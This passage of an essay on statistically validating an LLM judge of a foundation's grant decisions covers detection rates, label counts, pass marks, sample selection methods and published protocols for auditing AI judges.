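The weights matter when the judge is better in one group. Say it catches 68 of the 80 unsound decisions in the first group and three of the five in the second. Simply adding these up gives 71 / 85, or 84%. With the weights, the detection rate is:

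(68 × 5 + 3 × 20) / (80 × 5 + 5 × 20) = 400 / 500 = 80%

The margin is then about 11 points, because each of the five decisions in the second group counts for so much.

Oversampling the decisions that the judge flagged saves much less work than it might seem to. Suppose the judge flags 625 decisions, 400 of them unsound, and passes 4,375, of which 100 are unsound. People who label only the flagged decisions will learn that 64% of the flags are right, but nothing about the 100 misses. Every unsound decision they find will be one that the judge caught, so its detection rate will appear to be 100% when it is actually 80%.

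They therefore have to label passed decisions too, and only about one in 44 of those is unsound. Even with the most efficient split between flags and passes, a 10-point margin requires about 520 labels, about 470 of them for decisions the judge passed. To reduce the number of labels further, the foundation needs a warning sign other than the judge's verdict, such as the referees' objections.

### Separate offices and a fixed pass mark

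The reviewer can infer little about how the judge does in office B, where officers settle objections by phone, from a 10-point margin for the whole foundation. Getting the same margin for that office takes about 62 of its own unsound decisions, but if it made 500 decisions and a tenth were unsound, it has only 50. Even if the reviewer read every file there, the margin for how the judge will do on the office's future decisions would be about 11 points. Comparing offices takes even more labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the judge catches 80% of unsound decisions in one office and 60% in the other, the foundation needs about 80 unsound decisions from each.

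The foundation should also choose its measure and pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise someone can nearly always find a measure on which the judge did well. If the question is whether the model may replace a colleague, the pass mark can be based on how well a colleague does, as in the Alternative Annotator Test.

A sample large enough to estimate the detection rate may be too small for a good judge to pass reliably. Suppose the board requires a rate above 70% and accepts a 5% risk of passing a judge whose true rate is exactly 70%. With 62 unsound decisions, a judge has to catch at least 50 to pass. A judge whose true rate is 80% would pass only about half the time. For that judge to pass four times in five, the foundation needs about 120 unsound decisions.

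If the judge fails and the foundation rewrites the prompt, the old test files become tuning files. The foundation therefore needs other labelled files for the retest, either held back from the first test or newly labelled.

### What 6% to 15% means in practice

Rubin and Grissom suggest that far fewer labels may be enough. In their study of aspiring principals' answers about hiring teachers, they calculated the intraclass correlation between the model's scores and the human scores in samples of different sizes. For the written answers, samples of 6% to 15%, depending on the part of the rubric, gave a correlation within 10% of the correlation for all the answers.

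The test had 141 written answers, so 6% to 15% is about 9 to 21 answers. For the 93 interview answers, the range was 6% to 26%, or about 6 to 24 answers. Getting within 5% took 11 to 42 written answers or 7 to 33 interview answers.

These figures describe the average of 50 samples of each size, and an organisation draws only one. An average of 50 samples varies about seven times less than a single sample (√50 = 7.1), so it can be close to the full figure even when most of the individual samples are far from it. The highest coefficient for reasoning in the written answers was 0.74. A standard approximation gives these intervals around it for a single sample:

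| Written answers scored | Share of the 141 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **9** | 6% | 0.23 to 0.93 |
| **21** | 15% | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| **42** | 30% | 0.57 to 0.85 |
| **80** | 57% | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| **141** | 100% | 0.66 to 0.81 |

A single sample of 21 answers would land within 10% of the full figure only a little more than half the time, and a sample of nine only a little more than a third of the time. Rubin and Grissom quote Koo and Li's advice to classify a coefficient by its 95% interval. With 21 answers, that interval runs from poor to good on Koo and Li's scale.

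The sample is also better specified as a number of labels than as a percentage of decisions, because precision depends almost entirely on the number. Scoring 6% of the foundation's 5,000 decisions would give 300 labels, which is plenty for this coefficient, but scoring 6% of a small charity's 100 decisions would give only six.

### Using models to choose the files

Rubin and Grissom also recommend using the model to choose which answers people should rescore, preferably those whose scores vary most between runs. The model's stated confidence was less useful, because about nine in ten of its ratings were between 0.6 and 1.0. Answers that the model scores inconsistently are a good place to look for vague criteria, but they are a poor sample for measuring agreement, because they are probably harder than average and they leave out mistakes that the model makes the same way every time.

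Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other models to choose a more typical sample. For the foundation, the method would go like this:

1. Run the judge and several other models on all the files.
2. Measure how well the judge agrees with the other models overall.
3. Draw 20 random samples of, say, 30 files.
4. Choose the sample in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the overall figure, and have people label it.

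Unell and colleagues tested this on 15 sets of human scores, mostly for AI-written text, using 5 to 50 labels from pools of 300 items. The average error in the estimated agreement was 18.7% lower than with random samples, and people needed to label about a third fewer items for the same accuracy. In a medical example, they estimated that 25 fewer labels, at five minutes each and $500 an hour, would save $1,041.67.

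The method had a lower average error than random selection in 84% of comparisons, but a single sample chosen by the method had a lower error than a single random sample only 54% of the time. With 50 labels, the two were about even. The method probably lowers the average error by avoiding the occasional very unrepresentative sample, which is useful when each label is expensive.

The method assumes that a sample that is typical for the models is also typical for people. It also wouldn't solve the foundation's main problem, because it is designed to pick a typical sample, and a typical sample of 50 decisions contains about five unsound ones.

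### Two published protocols

Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before anyone uses a judge, based on their tests with AI-written answers:

1. Report kappa (or Krippendorff's alpha) as the main figure.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure the preference for one position.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0. Turn off caching, because a system that returns its stored reply will look perfectly consistent.
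4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that the judge's choice of position is less than 10 percentage points away from an even split.

The limit in the last step is generous, since DeepSeek V3.2 would pass despite favouring one position 59% of the time. Norman and colleagues set no minimum kappa and leave the number of labels to future research.

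*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises the guidance on auditing judges of AI output that Google published in October 2026. It has three parts. Teams should score the same output several times and treat large swings in the score as a sign of an ambiguous rubric. They should compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance. They should also use several judges, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models on the same output. Microsoft likewise lists agreement with people, consistency between runs and agreement between models as its three tests of a judge.

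Recent research supports the advice to judge one criterion at a time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that judges of AI output were usually more lenient about a rule when it was part of a longer list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that a reply about giving melatonin to a 10-year-old broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the same reply against a set of rules that included it. For every model tested, the leniency grew with the number of rules. An organisation therefore needs to validate the judge in the form it will use. If it tests each criterion separately and later puts them all in one prompt to save money, the judge may miss more violations than the test suggested.

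The advice to compare different models is weaker. According to Google, checking whether models agree can help teams spot, without immediate human review, a judge that is getting worse. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they gave only about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of models shares errors to the same degree, two models would be worth about 1.4 independent votes. Comparing two models also can't reveal a change that affects both in the same way, which an anchor set would catch.

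Both protocols need additions when the judge assesses people's decisions. Norman and colleagues' position test applies only to pairs, so a foundation that judges one decision at a time should change the order of the score levels instead. It could use the reviewer's labels and a set of altered files with known answers in place of public benchmarks.

Correcting for chance isn't enough either, because two very different judges can have the same kappa. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are unsound. One judge catches 50 of them and wrongly flags 20 sound decisions, while another catches 80 and wrongly flags 84. Both have a kappa of 0.55. The second is better for filling the reviewer's queue, but the first would wrongly accuse far fewer officers. The foundation should therefore report the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct, separately for each office.

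A larger problem is that files can leave out information behind a decision, such as a phone call that settled a referee's doubt. More labels from the same files won't help, because the reviewer and the judge are missing the same information. The foundation could ask the officers about a random 30 of the decisions that both the judge and the reviewer called unsound. If the officers can show that they had a good reason in ten of those cases, about a third of the agreed "unsound" verdicts reflect incomplete records rather than bad decisions.
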